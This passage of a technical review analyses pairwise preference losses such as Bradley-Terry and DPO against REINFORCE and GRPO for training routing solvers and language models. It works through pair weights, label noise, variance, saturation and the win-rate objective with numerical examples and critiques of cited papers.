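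| Margin | Winner's probability divided by loser's | Pair weight, β = 1 | Pair weight, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.0275 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.881 | 0.0262 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.119 | 0.0238 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.018 | 0.0225 |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.000000002 | 0.0134 |

The weight never exceeds β. In REINFORCE, by contrast, a large enough reward gap can make any pair's update arbitrarily large. The sigmoid doesn't limit the scores, though, so a pair with a very large score difference can still produce a large gradient.

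The weight also shrinks as the margin grows. For the five tours with β = 1, if the model gives them all the same probability, every factor is ½ and the weights are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. If the best tour becomes 7.4 times as likely as each of the middle three, and each of those becomes 7.4 times as likely as the worst, the weights become 0.38, 1.00, 0, −1.00 and −0.38. Most of the update now goes to the tours of length 11 and 13, which the model still considers equally likely. The worst tour, which had by far the largest weight under REINFORCE, now has a small weight because the model already gives it a much lower probability than the others.

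At β = 0.05, the weight fades very slowly. It falls to half of its zero-margin value only when the winner is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely as the loser. Because a whole tour's probability is the product of its step probabilities, a 100-step tour reaches that ratio with an average ratio of only about 1.25 per step.

Both REINFORCE's advantages and the sigmoid make updates shrink as a solver improves. The advantages shrink because the tour lengths get closer, whereas the sigmoid shrinks the updates as the model learns the order of each pair more firmly. Pan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradient vanishes at large margins. They also suggest subtracting a constant γ inside the sigmoid for models with limited capacity. The weight then becomes β σ(γ − βm), so a pair keeps a substantial weight until the winner leads by more than γ/β.

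DPO measures the margin relative to its reference model, which changes when the weight becomes small. Suppose the reference model's margin on a pair is −10 and the current model's is −4. The relative margin is +6, and at β = 1 the weight is only 0.0025, even though the loser is 55 times as likely as the winner. The routing losses have no reference model, so they would give the same pair almost full weight at its margin of −4.

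Easy pairs can have a large combined weight even when each has a small one. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* for language models that solve tasks through many steps and tool calls. Suppose a batch has 100 easy pairs, each with a 95% probability on the right order, and ten hard ones at 50%. With β = 1, the combined weight is 100 × 0.05 = 5 for the easy pairs and 10 × 0.5 = 5 for the hard ones. Truong and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the right order. At γ = 2, the combined weights fall to about 0.04 for the easy pairs and 3 for the hard ones.

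Their model's accuracy on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, rose from 36.2% without this factor to 41.7% at γ = 2, then fell to 35.4% at γ = 5. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it rose from 43.3% to 50.0% and fell back to 43.3%, a difference of two questions out of 30. These results are weak evidence that the standard sigmoid may fade too slowly for some data.

### The two-action example with a pairwise loss

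In the example with two equally likely actions and rewards of 11 and 10, leave-one-out REINFORCE makes an update of 0.5 when the two samples differ and none when they are identical. The pairwise loss does the same at β = 1. When the samples differ, the margin is zero because both actions are equally likely, so the update is σ(0) × (½ + ½) = 0.5. The updates from both methods therefore have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625.

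Now multiply both rewards by ten.

| Rewards | Estimator | Mean gradient | Variance | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10 | Leave-one-out REINFORCE | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 11 and 10 | Pairwise loss, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 110 and 100 | Leave-one-out REINFORCE | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1 |
| 110 and 100 | Pairwise loss, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 110 and 100 | Pairwise loss, β = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.000625 | 1 |

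REINFORCE's variance is now 100 times that of the pairwise loss at β = 1 and 10,000 times at β = 0.1. Both factors are within the range that Fan and colleagues reported, but neither reflects a reduction in noise relative to the signal, because the noise-to-signal ratio is 1 in every row.

As training proceeds, the sigmoid can also lower the variance without improving the noise-to-signal ratio. If the rewards are again 11 and 10, and the network has learned to pick the better action 90% of the time, two samples differ with probability 0.18. When they do, the REINFORCE update is still 0.5, but the pairwise update at β = 1 is only 0.1 because the better action is nine times as likely as the other. The variances are 0.0369 for REINFORCE and 0.0015 for the pairwise loss, a 25-fold difference, but the noise-to-signal ratio is about 4.6 for both.

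The ratio stays the same in these cases because every pair that contributes has the same weight. A weight can reduce noise relative to the signal only by changing how much some pairs count compared with others. Suppose half the training instances have rewards of 11 and 10 and the other half have rewards of 1,100 and 1,000, with the same network parameter controlling both choices. Each update uses two samples for one randomly drawn instance. When the samples differ, the REINFORCE update is 0.5 or 50, depending on the instance, while the pairwise update is always 0.5. The noise-to-signal ratio is 2.9 for REINFORCE and 1 for the pairwise loss.

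This improvement is real and comes from the sign. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group, as GRPO does, would work just as well here, because with two samples it also turns every nonzero gap into the same number. It would do worse than the sign if a group contained an outlier, as in the example of the five tours. The example here also favors the sign because both kinds of instance require the same change in the parameter. If they required different changes, REINFORCE would mostly follow the instances with large rewards, while the pairwise loss would weight both kinds equally. The sign can therefore change the training objective as well as reduce the noise.

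### Removing the sigmoid leaves REINFORCE on ranks

Pan and colleagues also train with a version of their loss that keeps the sign and drops the sigmoid. Their method allows any increasing function f in place of the sigmoid, with the loss −log f(βm). Differentiating gives the pair weight

β f′(βm) / f(βm)

For the sigmoid, this weight is β σ(−βm), as before. For the exponential, f′ = f, so the weight is β at every margin. The logarithm cancels the exponential, so the loss on a pair is −βm.

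A third choice is the Thurstone model, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution. Its weight shrinks faster than Bradley-Terry's when the model being trained has the order right, and grows without limit when that model has it wrong. Pairwise losses therefore don't all have a bounded weight, and Bradley-Terry's is bounded because of the sigmoid. With β = 1, the Thurstone weight at a margin of 4 is about 0.0001, compared with 0.018 for Bradley-Terry. At a margin of −4, it is 4.2, compared with 0.98.

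The exponential isn't a probability, since it exceeds 1 at any positive margin, so this "preference function" no longer models the outcome of a comparison. What it does instead becomes clear when the terms are collected by tour. Each tour's score gets a weight proportional to its wins minus its losses. Let Rᵢ be the number of tours in the group that tour i beats. Without ties, its wins minus its losses are 2(Rᵢ − R̄), where R̄ is the group's average. For K tours, the update from the published code is

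(2β/K) × (1/K) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) sᵢ

This is REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline, applied to the tour's rank instead of its length.

Pan and colleagues list the exponential function in their settings for vehicle routing with POMO and Sym-NCO, for factory scheduling, and for travelling-salesman problems with 500 to 10,000 cities. The sigmoid can't explain any advantage over REINFORCE in those experiments, because their loss doesn't include one.

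The temperature β has a different role without the sigmoid. Pan and colleagues describe it as balancing exploration against exploitation, which follows from the entropy term in their derivation. In the exponential version, β only multiplies the whole loss, so with plain gradient descent it is just part of the learning rate. For the large travelling-salesman problems they used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient and so cancels most of the effect of β.

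Even with the sigmoid, a small temperature brings the loss close to REINFORCE on ranks. For small βm,

−log σ(βm) ≈ log 2 − βm/2 + β²m²/8

The middle term is the exponential loss at half strength. The last term is a penalty on the squared margin, which pulls the probabilities of the two tours towards each other. At β = 0.05 and a margin of 4, the penalty lowers the pair weight by only 10%. It can still build up over a batch because it always shrinks the margin, while the middle term pushes a tour up in some comparisons and down in others. At small β, the sigmoid's main effect is therefore to mildly discourage concentrating probability on a few tours, not to reduce variance.

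Pan and colleagues plot the weights that trained solvers receive under each method. REINFORCE's advantages form a narrow peak around zero, while the preference weights spread widely on both sides. Pan and colleagues interpret the wider spread as a better ability to tell good tours from bad, but width alone doesn't show this, because measuring the same tours in smaller units would widen REINFORCE's peak without adding information. A difference in the shape of the distribution would be better evidence, since a change of units can't produce it.

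### Whether GRPO and DPO are the same method

The pairwise view has led some researchers to argue that GRPO and DPO are closer than they look. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, subtitled their paper "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO" and recast GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong answers. Truong and colleagues give a formal version. Suppose c of the K answers in a group are correct, and the rewards are 1 and 0. GRPO then gives equal weight to every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, as Li, Lan and Qi also found, and its gradient is

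(√(c(K − c)) / K) × average of (s⁺ − s⁻)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of a correct and an incorrect answer, and the average runs over all such pairs. DPO's gradient is built from the same score differences, with weights β σ(−βm). All the weights are positive, so Truong and colleagues call the two methods pairwise equivalent "up to positive weighting".

The factor in front depends on how hard the prompt is. In a group of eight, GRPO's factor is 0.50 with four correct answers and 0.33 with one. Leave-one-out REINFORCE, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has factors of 0.29 and 0.13. Compared with leave-one-out REINFORCE, GRPO gives relatively more weight to prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. DPO's weight depends only on the log-likelihoods of the two answers, not on the success rate.

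The theorem assumes 0/1 rewards and no clipping, which GRPO uses to limit updates when it reuses a batch several times. In Li, Lan and Qi's pairwise form with clipping, a correct answer stops contributing once its probability has risen by a fraction ε since sampling, and an incorrect one stops once its probability has fallen by ε. Like the sigmoid, clipping reduces the contribution of pairs on which the model has made progress. But clipping cuts off suddenly, based on how far each answer's probability has moved since sampling, while the sigmoid fades gradually with the margin. On the first update after sampling, no probabilities have changed, so clipping has no effect.

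GRPO also commonly averages over the tokens in each answer. *SPS* (2026), which uses the contrastive form from *It Takes Two*, includes this division by answer length. The matching pairwise loss is therefore length-normalised, unlike standard DPO.

Truong and colleagues prove that DPO and GRPO agree on which answer in each pair should gain. This doesn't establish their conclusion that DPO keeps the same optimisation direction as GRPO, because two sums of the same vectors can point in very different directions, even if all the weights are positive. For example, if two pairs have score differences of (1, 4) and (1, −4), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an update of (1, 3.2), and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give (1, −3.2). The angle between these updates is about 145 degrees, so a small step along one would undo part of the other.

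In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) argues that GRPO and DPO are fundamentally different because GRPO's weights depend on the rest of the group. Gaikwad gives an example of four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, their advantages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. If it contains all four, the gap between the first two falls to about 0.9. Under DPO, the margin between two answers is the same whatever else is in the batch.

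The calculation is right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Gaikwad's. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the weight of every pair in the group by the same number. The first pair of answers has a reward gap of 0.4 and the next pair a gap of 0.3, so their weights stay in the ratio 4 to 3 whatever other answers are in the group. The division only changes how much this prompt counts compared with other prompts in the batch.

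Gaikwad also classifies leave-one-out REINFORCE as group-dependent. Each answer's advantage does depend on the others, but the difference between two answers' advantages is K/(K − 1) times their reward gap. For a fixed group size, replacing another answer in the group with a much worse one doesn't change that difference. The dependence that Gaikwad found in GRPO comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it disappears without that division.

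These results are compatible because the theorem concerns the score differences from which both gradients are built, while Gaikwad's example concerns the weights on those differences. Gaikwad also notes that objectives with the same optimum can have gradients of different sizes, so proving that two losses share an optimum would not show that they are equally noisy.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) separately argues that DPO shouldn't count as an improved estimator for maximising expected reward, because it replaces that problem with another one. It adds that DPO gives up exploration because it doesn't sample from the current policy. The routing solvers do sample from the current policy, so only the objection about the objective applies to them. A pair weight other than the reward gap generally changes the expected gradient as well as its noise.

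## Sources of variance in the pairwise estimator

The pairwise gradient uses only the sign of each comparison, which protects it from outlying rewards but makes wrong labels and near ties more harmful than they are under REINFORCE. Sampling only a few solutions per instance adds noise to both methods.

### Near ties and wrong labels

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* that exact ties drop out of the standard pairwise loss. Near ties, however, keep their full weight. A person or reward model picking the winners will make most of its mistakes on these pairs, and each mistake swaps winner and loser, which reverses the direction of the update.

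In the earlier example of two equally likely actions, suppose the judge names the wrong winner 45% of the time. At β = 1, a pair of different actions gives an update of +0.5 if the label is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. The mean over such pairs is 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.05, a tenth of its value with perfect labels. Half of all pairs contain the same action twice and contribute nothing, so the overall mean is 0.025 and the variance is 0.124. The noise-to-signal ratio is 199, compared with 1 for perfect labels. For an error rate ε, the ratio is 2/(1 − 2ε)² − 1.

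REINFORCE would also do poorly if every pair were a near tie, but it does better when near ties are mixed with clear cases. Suppose half the pairs have a true reward gap of 1 and half a gap of 0.0126, and the judge's estimate of each gap has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.1. The judge then picks the wrong winner in 45% of the near ties and almost never in the clear pairs. If every pair consists of two different actions, the ratio is 2.3 for the pairwise loss and 1.0 for REINFORCE, which gives the near ties very little weight. Dropping the near ties would lower the ratio for the pairwise loss to 1.0 as well.

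A routing program computes tour lengths exactly, so its labels are always correct, but they can still be effectively random to the network. If one of two similar detours is slightly shorter on some maps and slightly longer on others, for reasons the network can't detect, the gradient changes direction between maps. The small difference in length doesn't make these updates smaller, because the label shows only which tour is shorter.

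*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the loss for a known error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

[(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L(l, w) is the loss with the labels swapped. On average, this equals the loss with the true labels, but the correction doesn't make the labels more informative. At an error rate of 45%, the division by 0.1 turns the updates of ±0.5 into ±5. The mean is right again, the variance is 100 times larger, and the noise-to-signal ratio is still 199. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, where the divisor is a much milder 0.9 to 0.6.

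The formula also assumes the same error rate for every pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests a noise model that it describes as more realistic, in which labels flip more often when the compared items are close. Under that model, a single error rate would overcorrect clear pairs and undercorrect near ties.

In practice, training can tolerate a fair amount of label noise. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that DPO's win rate against the PaLM 2-L model on the Plasma Plan benchmark was 83.0% with 10% of the labels flipped and 79.6% with 30% flipped, compared with 47.7% before preference training. In the two-action example, the same increase in errors would raise the noise-to-signal ratio from 2.1 to 11.5. The paper's own method uses soft labels, which record how likely one answer is to be better. Its win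 rate was higher at both noise levels but fell nearly as much, from 84.3% to 81.1%.

### Putting the size of the gap back

Several routing methods restore some of the information lost by keeping only the sign of the reward gap. Zhang and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by 1 + λ × (reward gap / average gap in the batch). At λ = 1, a near tie has half the weight of an average pair. As λ grows, the factor becomes nearly proportional to the gap, as in REINFORCE.

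The training loss also includes the loss for the opposite order, with a weight of 1. For a single pair, the value of βm that minimises this combined loss is log(1 + λ × gap / average gap). This value is zero for a tie and, at λ = 1, 0.69 for a pair with the average gap, so training on near ties now pulls the two probabilities together instead of driving them apart.

*BOPO* (2025) instead multiplies the margin by the loser's objective value divided by the winner's. At a margin of zero, this multiplies the pair weight by 1.25 for tours of length 8 and 10, and by 1.001 for tours of length 10 and 10.01, so the near tie has about 80% of the weight of the clear win.

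*APO2CS* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap twice. Let g be a pair's gap divided by the largest gap in its group. The method multiplies the loss by 1 + g and adds cg inside the sigmoid, where c is a constant. The first change raises the weight of a large gap, but the second lowers it by making the pair look better ordered than it is. When the two solutions are equally likely, the largest gap gets only 8% more weight than a near tie if c = 1, and less weight than a near tie if c is above about 1.1. The method is meant to give larger gaps more weight.

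### Prompts without a clear preference

Let q be the probability that the judge prefers answer i to answer j, and let p = σ(βm) be the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the same outcome. Averaged over the judge's possible labels, the weight on sᵢ − sⱼ is

β [q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p] = β(q − p)

At the start of DPO training, the model is identical to its reference, so p is ½ for every pair. The average weight is then β(q − ½), while each update has a weight of ±β/2. If the judge has no clear preference between any of the answers to a prompt, that prompt adds noise and almost no signal.

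Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, turn this idea into a way of choosing training data. They define a prompt's preference variance as the variance of p over pairs of answers sampled from the model, which can be at most 0.25. They then bound the length of the prompt's expected DPO gradient by

8β × (maximum answer length) × γ × (preference variance)^(1/3)

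where γ limits how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters. The proof first takes the pairs whose p is within some distance c of ½. Their weights are nearly equal, so their scores nearly cancel, and what remains is proportional to c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the other pairs make up at most a fraction (preference variance)/c² of the total. Choosing c to balance the two parts gives the cube root.

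However, the proof draws both the "winner" and the "loser" from the model without a label from a judge. Real DPO pairs are labelled, and the bound fails for them at the first step. Every p is ½ at that step, so the preference variance is zero, and the bound would require the gradient to be zero too, which would mean DPO could never start learning. A valid bound for that step uses the judge's preferences, q, instead. For pairs sampled from the model, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the length of the mean gradient to β × √Var(q) × √(2E‖s‖²).

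Guo and colleagues' experiments are closer to this second bound, because they estimate preference variance with a separate reward model and five sampled answers per prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the UltraFeedback dataset, using its original preference labels. The win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 37.0% with only the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance, and peaked at 36.5% with all the prompts. The length-controlled win rates, which adjust for a bias towards long answers, were 34.3% and 32.5% respectively.

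These differences are close to the reported standard errors of 1–2 points, and there was no control run on a random 10% of prompts. Other experiments compared the high-variance half of the prompts with a random half, using a reward model to choose the winners. The high-variance half had a higher length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Together, these results suggest that avoiding prompts full of near ties helps a little.

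### More pairs than independent samples

Eight sampled tours give 28 pairs, but far less information than 28 separately sampled pairs. Each tour appears in seven comparisons, so an unusual tour affects all seven. The Hoeffding decomposition, which earlier separated the noise of leave-one-out REINFORCE, also works for the pairwise loss, because a pair's gradient doesn't depend on the order in which its two tours are listed. It splits the variance of one pair into 2A + B, where A is the part due to each tour alone and B the part that depends on the combination. The average over all pairs from K tours has variance

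4A/K + 2B/(K(K − 1))

The first term shrinks as the number of tours grows, and only the second shrinks as the number of pairs grows. If the two parts of a single pair's variance are equal (B = 2A), the two terms add up to the single-pair variance divided by K − 1. Eight tours, which form 28 pairs, therefore reduce the variance by a factor of 7, while 28 separate pairs would reduce it by a factor of 28 but require 56 tours. For leave-one-out REINFORCE, having two equal parts means that the constants c₂ and c₃ in the error formula of Gong and colleagues are equal.

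The source of labelling errors also affects the variance. If a person judges every pair separately and makes independent mistakes, the noise falls with the number of pairs. When a reward model instead scores each answer once, a single overrated answer wins many comparisons it should have lost, so the noise falls only with K.

Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015) proved in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* that when there are too many pairs to compute, learning from a random selection of them preserves the rate at which the error falls, even if the number of pairs selected is only proportional to the number of samples. With the equal split above, 64 random pairs from 64 tours have about twice the variance of all 2,016 pairs. *Trade-offs in Large-Scale Distributed Tuplewise Estimation and Learning* (2019) cites earlier work in which randomly drawn pairs led to much faster convergence than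 the same number of pairs from a small subsample.

In those settings, the samples already exist and comparing them takes a lot of work. In policy training, by contrast, generating the solutions takes most of the computation, and the gradient needs only one weighted score per solution, however many pairs it uses. Comparing all the pairs therefore makes sense, as long as nobody treats them as independent data.

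### Saturation

At a large temperature, pairs that the model already orders correctly get almost no weight. Suppose a batch has 95 such pairs with a margin of 4 and five misordered pairs with a margin of −4. One measure of the lost information is the effective number of pairs, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the pair weight. It equals the actual number when all the weights are equal.

| Temperature β | Share of total weight on the five misordered pairs | Effective number of pairs |
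|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 99.8 |
| 1 | 74% | 9.0 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 5.0 |

If the score differences are independent and similar in size, the gradient at β = 3 is about as noisy as an average over five pairs, although the program generated solutions for 100. Concentrating on mistakes is useful when the labels are right, because the model still has to learn to order those pairs correctly. But if the five pairs were instead ones that the model orders correctly and the judge mislabelled, they would have the same weights, and 74% of the total weight at β = 1 would push the model in the wrong direction. *ROPO* (2024) identifies this weakness in DPO, whose weight grows as the model's ranking disagrees more strongly with the label, and proposes a more conservative weight.

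With noisy labels, learning on a pair stops when p reaches q, because the average weight β(q − p) is then zero. If 10% of labels are wrong, this happens at p = 0.9. Individual updates continue after that, but they are pure noise for the pair.

Routing solvers mostly avoid saturation by using small temperatures. Pan and colleagues generally recommend 0.001 to 0.01 for routing, which is lower than the 0.05 in their 100-city settings. At 0.01, a pair with a margin of 20 keeps 90% of its zero-margin weight. The temperature of 3.5 that Fan and colleagues use is also mild after length normalisation. For 100-step tours with the same total margin, the weight is about two-thirds of its zero-margin value.

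### Steps that two solutions share

If two solutions begin with the same steps, the scores of those steps are identical and cancel in s_w − s_l. Suppose two 100-step tours share their first 60 steps, and the scores of different steps are perpendicular, each with a squared length of 1. Then s_w − s_l has a squared length of 80, compared with 200 if the tours shared no steps.

With a fixed baseline b, REINFORCE multiplies the scores of the shared opening steps by (rᵢ − b) + (rⱼ − b). If b is too low, the update makes the opening more likely even when it is no better than any other. In the pairwise gradient, the shared scores cancel, which removes this noise. This helps most when there is nothing left to learn about the opening, or when the sampler is designed to generate two continuations of the same partial solution. Only comparisons with solutions that begin differently can reveal a poor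 opening.

REINFORCE with a group baseline also cancels the scores of shared steps, because its gradient is built from the same score differences. The cancellation doesn't happen in every solver. POMO, for example, starts each tour of an instance from a different city, so no two tours have the same opening. Length normalisation also prevents complete cancellation when the solutions have different lengths. If the winner has 50 steps and the loser 100, each shared step's score keeps a weight of 1/50 − 1/100 = 0.01.

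### When the margin is itself an estimate

Routing solvers and ordinary language models can compute a solution's log-likelihood directly, but masked diffusion models can't. They generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds, and calculating an answer's exact probability takes too much compute. Developers use a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead, which they estimate by masking random parts of the answer and checking how well the model predicts them.

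*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu et al., 2025) studies what this does to DPO. The margin now combines four noisy estimates, one from the current model and one from the reference for each of the two answers. Even if these estimates are unbiased, the loss is biased because the log-sigmoid is curved. For example, if the true value of the scaled margin βm is 2 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the sigmoid factor averages 0.26 instead of 0.12.

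Write M for the estimated scaled margin of a pair. Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias it adds to the loss is at most E[√Var(M)], and that the added variance for one pair is at most 4E[Var(M)]. For the gradient, their bounds are

bias ≤ E[(C/4)√Var(M) + √Var(∇M)]

variance ≤ E[(C²/8)Var(M) + Var(∇M)]

where C limits the length of ∇M. The proof of the last bound omits the cross terms of a squared sum, but a bound with twice the second term does hold. In either form, reducing the noise in the margin and in its gradient limits the damage.

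There are three remedies for the variance due to estimating the margin. The first is to average over more masked copies of each answer. The second is to draw a new masking level, called a timestep, for every copy instead of using the same level for several copies. The third is to give the current model and the reference the same masked copies, so that much of the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Tests of these remedies on LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, measured this variance.

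| Timesteps × copies per timestep | Same copies for both models | Margin variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1% |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4% |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3% |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8% |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3% |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0% |

Using different masked copies for the two models multiplied the margin variance by about 1,000 but the gradient variance by only about 4. The reference model isn't being trained, so its errors don't enter ∇M. They affect the gradient only through the sigmoid factor, which stays between 0 and 1 however wrong the margin is. The margin's standard deviation is about 47, so that factor is close to 0 or 1 almost at random.

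All six settings use the same loss, so a change of units can't explain the differences in gradient variance. The settings affected benchmark scores less consistently. Without shared copies, accuracy on the programming benchmark HumanEval fell from 51.2% to 47.0%, but the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 13.9 to 15.6.

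## What the pairwise gradient optimises instead of expected reward

The sign and the sigmoid change the average gradient as well as the noise around it. REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the expected reward, so its errors average out with enough samples. The pairwise gradient has a different average, and more samples don't remove the difference. Its variance is lower partly because this other quantity is easier to estimate.

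### The win rate against a frozen copy

Draw two solutions y and y′ independently from the current policy, with rewards r and r′ and scores s and s′. Zhang and colleagues prove in an appendix that

∇E[r] = ½ E[(r − r′)(s − s′)]

which is the expected value of leave-one-out REINFORCE with two samples. Now replace the reward difference with its sign h, which is +1 if y is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 for a tie. Swapping y and y′ reverses both h and s − s′, so the two halves of the product have the same average:

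½ E[h(s − s′)] = E[h s]

If y′ is drawn from a frozen copy of the policy, only the probability of y depends on the parameters. Let W be the policy's win rate against the copy, counting a tie as half a win. The average of h is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which is 2W − 1. Differentiating gives E[h s] = 2∇W.

When βm is small, the sigmoid factor σ(−βm) is close to ½ and each pair contributes about (β/2)h(s − s′). The expected update is then 2β∇W, so the pairwise loss raises the win rate against the frozen copy. In the example of two equally likely actions with rewards of 11 and 10, ∇W is 0.125, so the expected update at β = 1 is 0.25, which matches the mean gradient found earlier.

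The pairwise gradient is in effect REINFORCE with each solution's reward replaced by its percentile among the policy's own samples. These percentiles shift as the policy improves. At the start of every update, the policy is compared with itself, so its win rate is exactly ½. Training therefore does not steadily increase any fixed quantity.

With rewards of 0 and 1, W equals ½ plus half the difference between the two policies' success rates. Its gradient is half the gradient of the success rate, so the sign doesn't change the target on problems with checkable answers. Because the exponential loss of Pan and colleagues gives every pair the same weight, it follows the win-rate gradient at every margin, not only small ones.

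### Entropy as the next term

The sigmoid factor expands as

σ(−z) = ½ − z/4 + z³/48 − …

Suppose that no two different solutions have exactly the same reward. The second term then contributes

−(β²/4) E[(log π(y) − log π(y′))(s − s′)]

to the expected update. The products that mix one solution's log-likelihood with the other's score average to zero, which leaves −(β²/2) E[log π(y) s]. The entropy of the policy is H = −E[log π(y)], and its gradient is −E[log π(y) s]. The expected update is therefore

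2β∇W + (β²/2)∇H + terms of order β⁴

The squared-margin penalty inside the Bradley-Terry loss acts, on average, as an entropy bonus. Its weight relative to the win rate is β/4, or 0.0125 at β = 0.05. This supports Pan and colleagues' description of the temperature as a control on exploration, at least while margins are small.

The result holds only if the samples are on-policy and the log-likelihoods are either not length-normalised or come from solutions of equal length. It also fails with 0/1 rewards, where most pairs tie. The penalty then only pulls the probabilities of right and wrong answers together, and doesn't spread probability among the right ones.

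Even when these conditions hold, the expansion is only useful for small βm. In the two-action example, the margin is 2.2 once the network picks the better action 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, the first two terms give an expected update of 0.0080, which matches the exact value. At β = 1, they give −0.009, while the exact value is +0.018, so the approximation has the wrong sign.

For a single pair at βm = 2, the actual pair weight is 0.12β, so the better solution keeps gaining. The two terms cancel at that point, which wrongly suggests that the entropy bonus would stop the policy from concentrating further.

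### A rare large reward

Win rate and expected reward can rank two options in opposite orders. Suppose option A always gets a reward of 1, while option B gets 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. B's expected reward is 10, but A wins 90% of comparisons between them.

In this example, a one-parameter policy chooses each option half the time. The table compares the gradients from two samples. Positive values raise the probability of A.

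| Estimator | Mean gradient | Variance | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | −2.25 | 117.6 | 23.2 |
| Pairwise loss, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.085 | 2.1 |

The pairwise gradient has about 1,400 times less variance than REINFORCE and a noise-to-signal ratio 11 times lower, but it moves the policy towards the option whose average reward is a tenth of B's. REINFORCE is noisy because B's rare reward produces an update of −49.5, while most other updates are 0.5 or zero. The pairwise gradient keeps only the sign of the reward difference, which removes this noise but also discards the size of the rare reward, the only evidence that B is better.

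The noise-to-signal ratio does not show this, because it compares each gradient with its own mean. It is a fair measure of how precisely a method estimates its target, whatever the target is.

Training settles where the model's probability that A beats B equals the true 90%. At β = 1, this means choosing A 90% of the time, for an average reward of 1.9. At β = 0.05, the margin has to reach 44, so the policy chooses A almost always and its average reward is about 1, whereas always choosing B would give 10.

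### When rewards are fixed and the policy is flexible

In the travelling-salesman problem, a tour on a given map always has the same length, so the shortest tour has the highest reward and beats every other tour in a pairwise comparison. A policy that could assign any probability to any tour on any map would maximise both expected reward and the pairwise objective by always building the shortest tour.

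Real networks share parameters between maps, so the two objectives can conflict again. For example, a habit might shorten the tour by 1% on nine maps out of ten and lengthen it by 50% on the tenth. It would win 90% of comparisons but make tours 4.1% longer on average. If the network can distinguish the tenth map from the others, it can drop the habit there, which removes the conflict. If it can't, training with the pairwise loss makes the habit more likely, while training with REINFORCE makes it less likely.

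A similar conflict can arise on a single map partway through training, because the network samples the rest of the tour after each choice. Suppose one first step always leads to a reward of 1. The other leads to a reward of 100 if the network continues well, which it does a tenth of the time, and 0 otherwise. If the network takes each first step half the time, the complete solutions with rewards of 1, 100 and 0 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45.

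If each solution has its own adjustable logit, the expected-reward gradient raises only the logit of the solution worth 100. The win-rate gradient raises the logit of the safe solution about four times as much, because the safe solution is common and usually wins. But the solution worth 100 never loses, so its logit keeps rising while that of the bad continuation falls. Once the solution worth 100 is more common than the bad continuation, the safe solution loses more comparisons than it wins, and its logit starts to fall. Both targets eventually lead to the same solution, as long as the network keeps sampling the solution worth 100 often enough to learn from it.

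### The entropy-regularised derivation

Pan and colleagues derive their loss from a different target, expected reward plus an entropy bonus, for which the best policy is proportional to exp(r/β). If training optimised this target, the pairwise loss would still maximise expected reward, with some extra exploration.

The labels prevent training from stopping at the stated optimal policy. The average pair weight is β(q − p), where q is the better solution's true chance of winning and p is the model's estimate of it. Pan and colleagues compute tour lengths exactly, so the shorter tour always wins, q = 1, and the weight stays positive at every finite margin. With tours of length 8 and 10 and β = 1, the stated optimal policy has a margin of 2 and picks the shorter tour 88% of the time. The pair weight at that policy is still 0.12, so training continues past it. Training would stop there only if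 the shorter tour lost 12% of its comparisons.

A second argument is that changing the units of reward, which multiplies all rewards by a positive number, leaves the labels unchanged but changes the stated optimum. If the tour lengths are 80 and 100 instead of 8 and 10, exp(r/β) favours the short tour by a factor of about 485 million instead of 7.4. A loss that receives the same labels in both cases can't have both policies as its optimum. Pan and colleagues' proposition on shifted rewards is correct, but it covers adding a constant to the rewards, not rescaling them.

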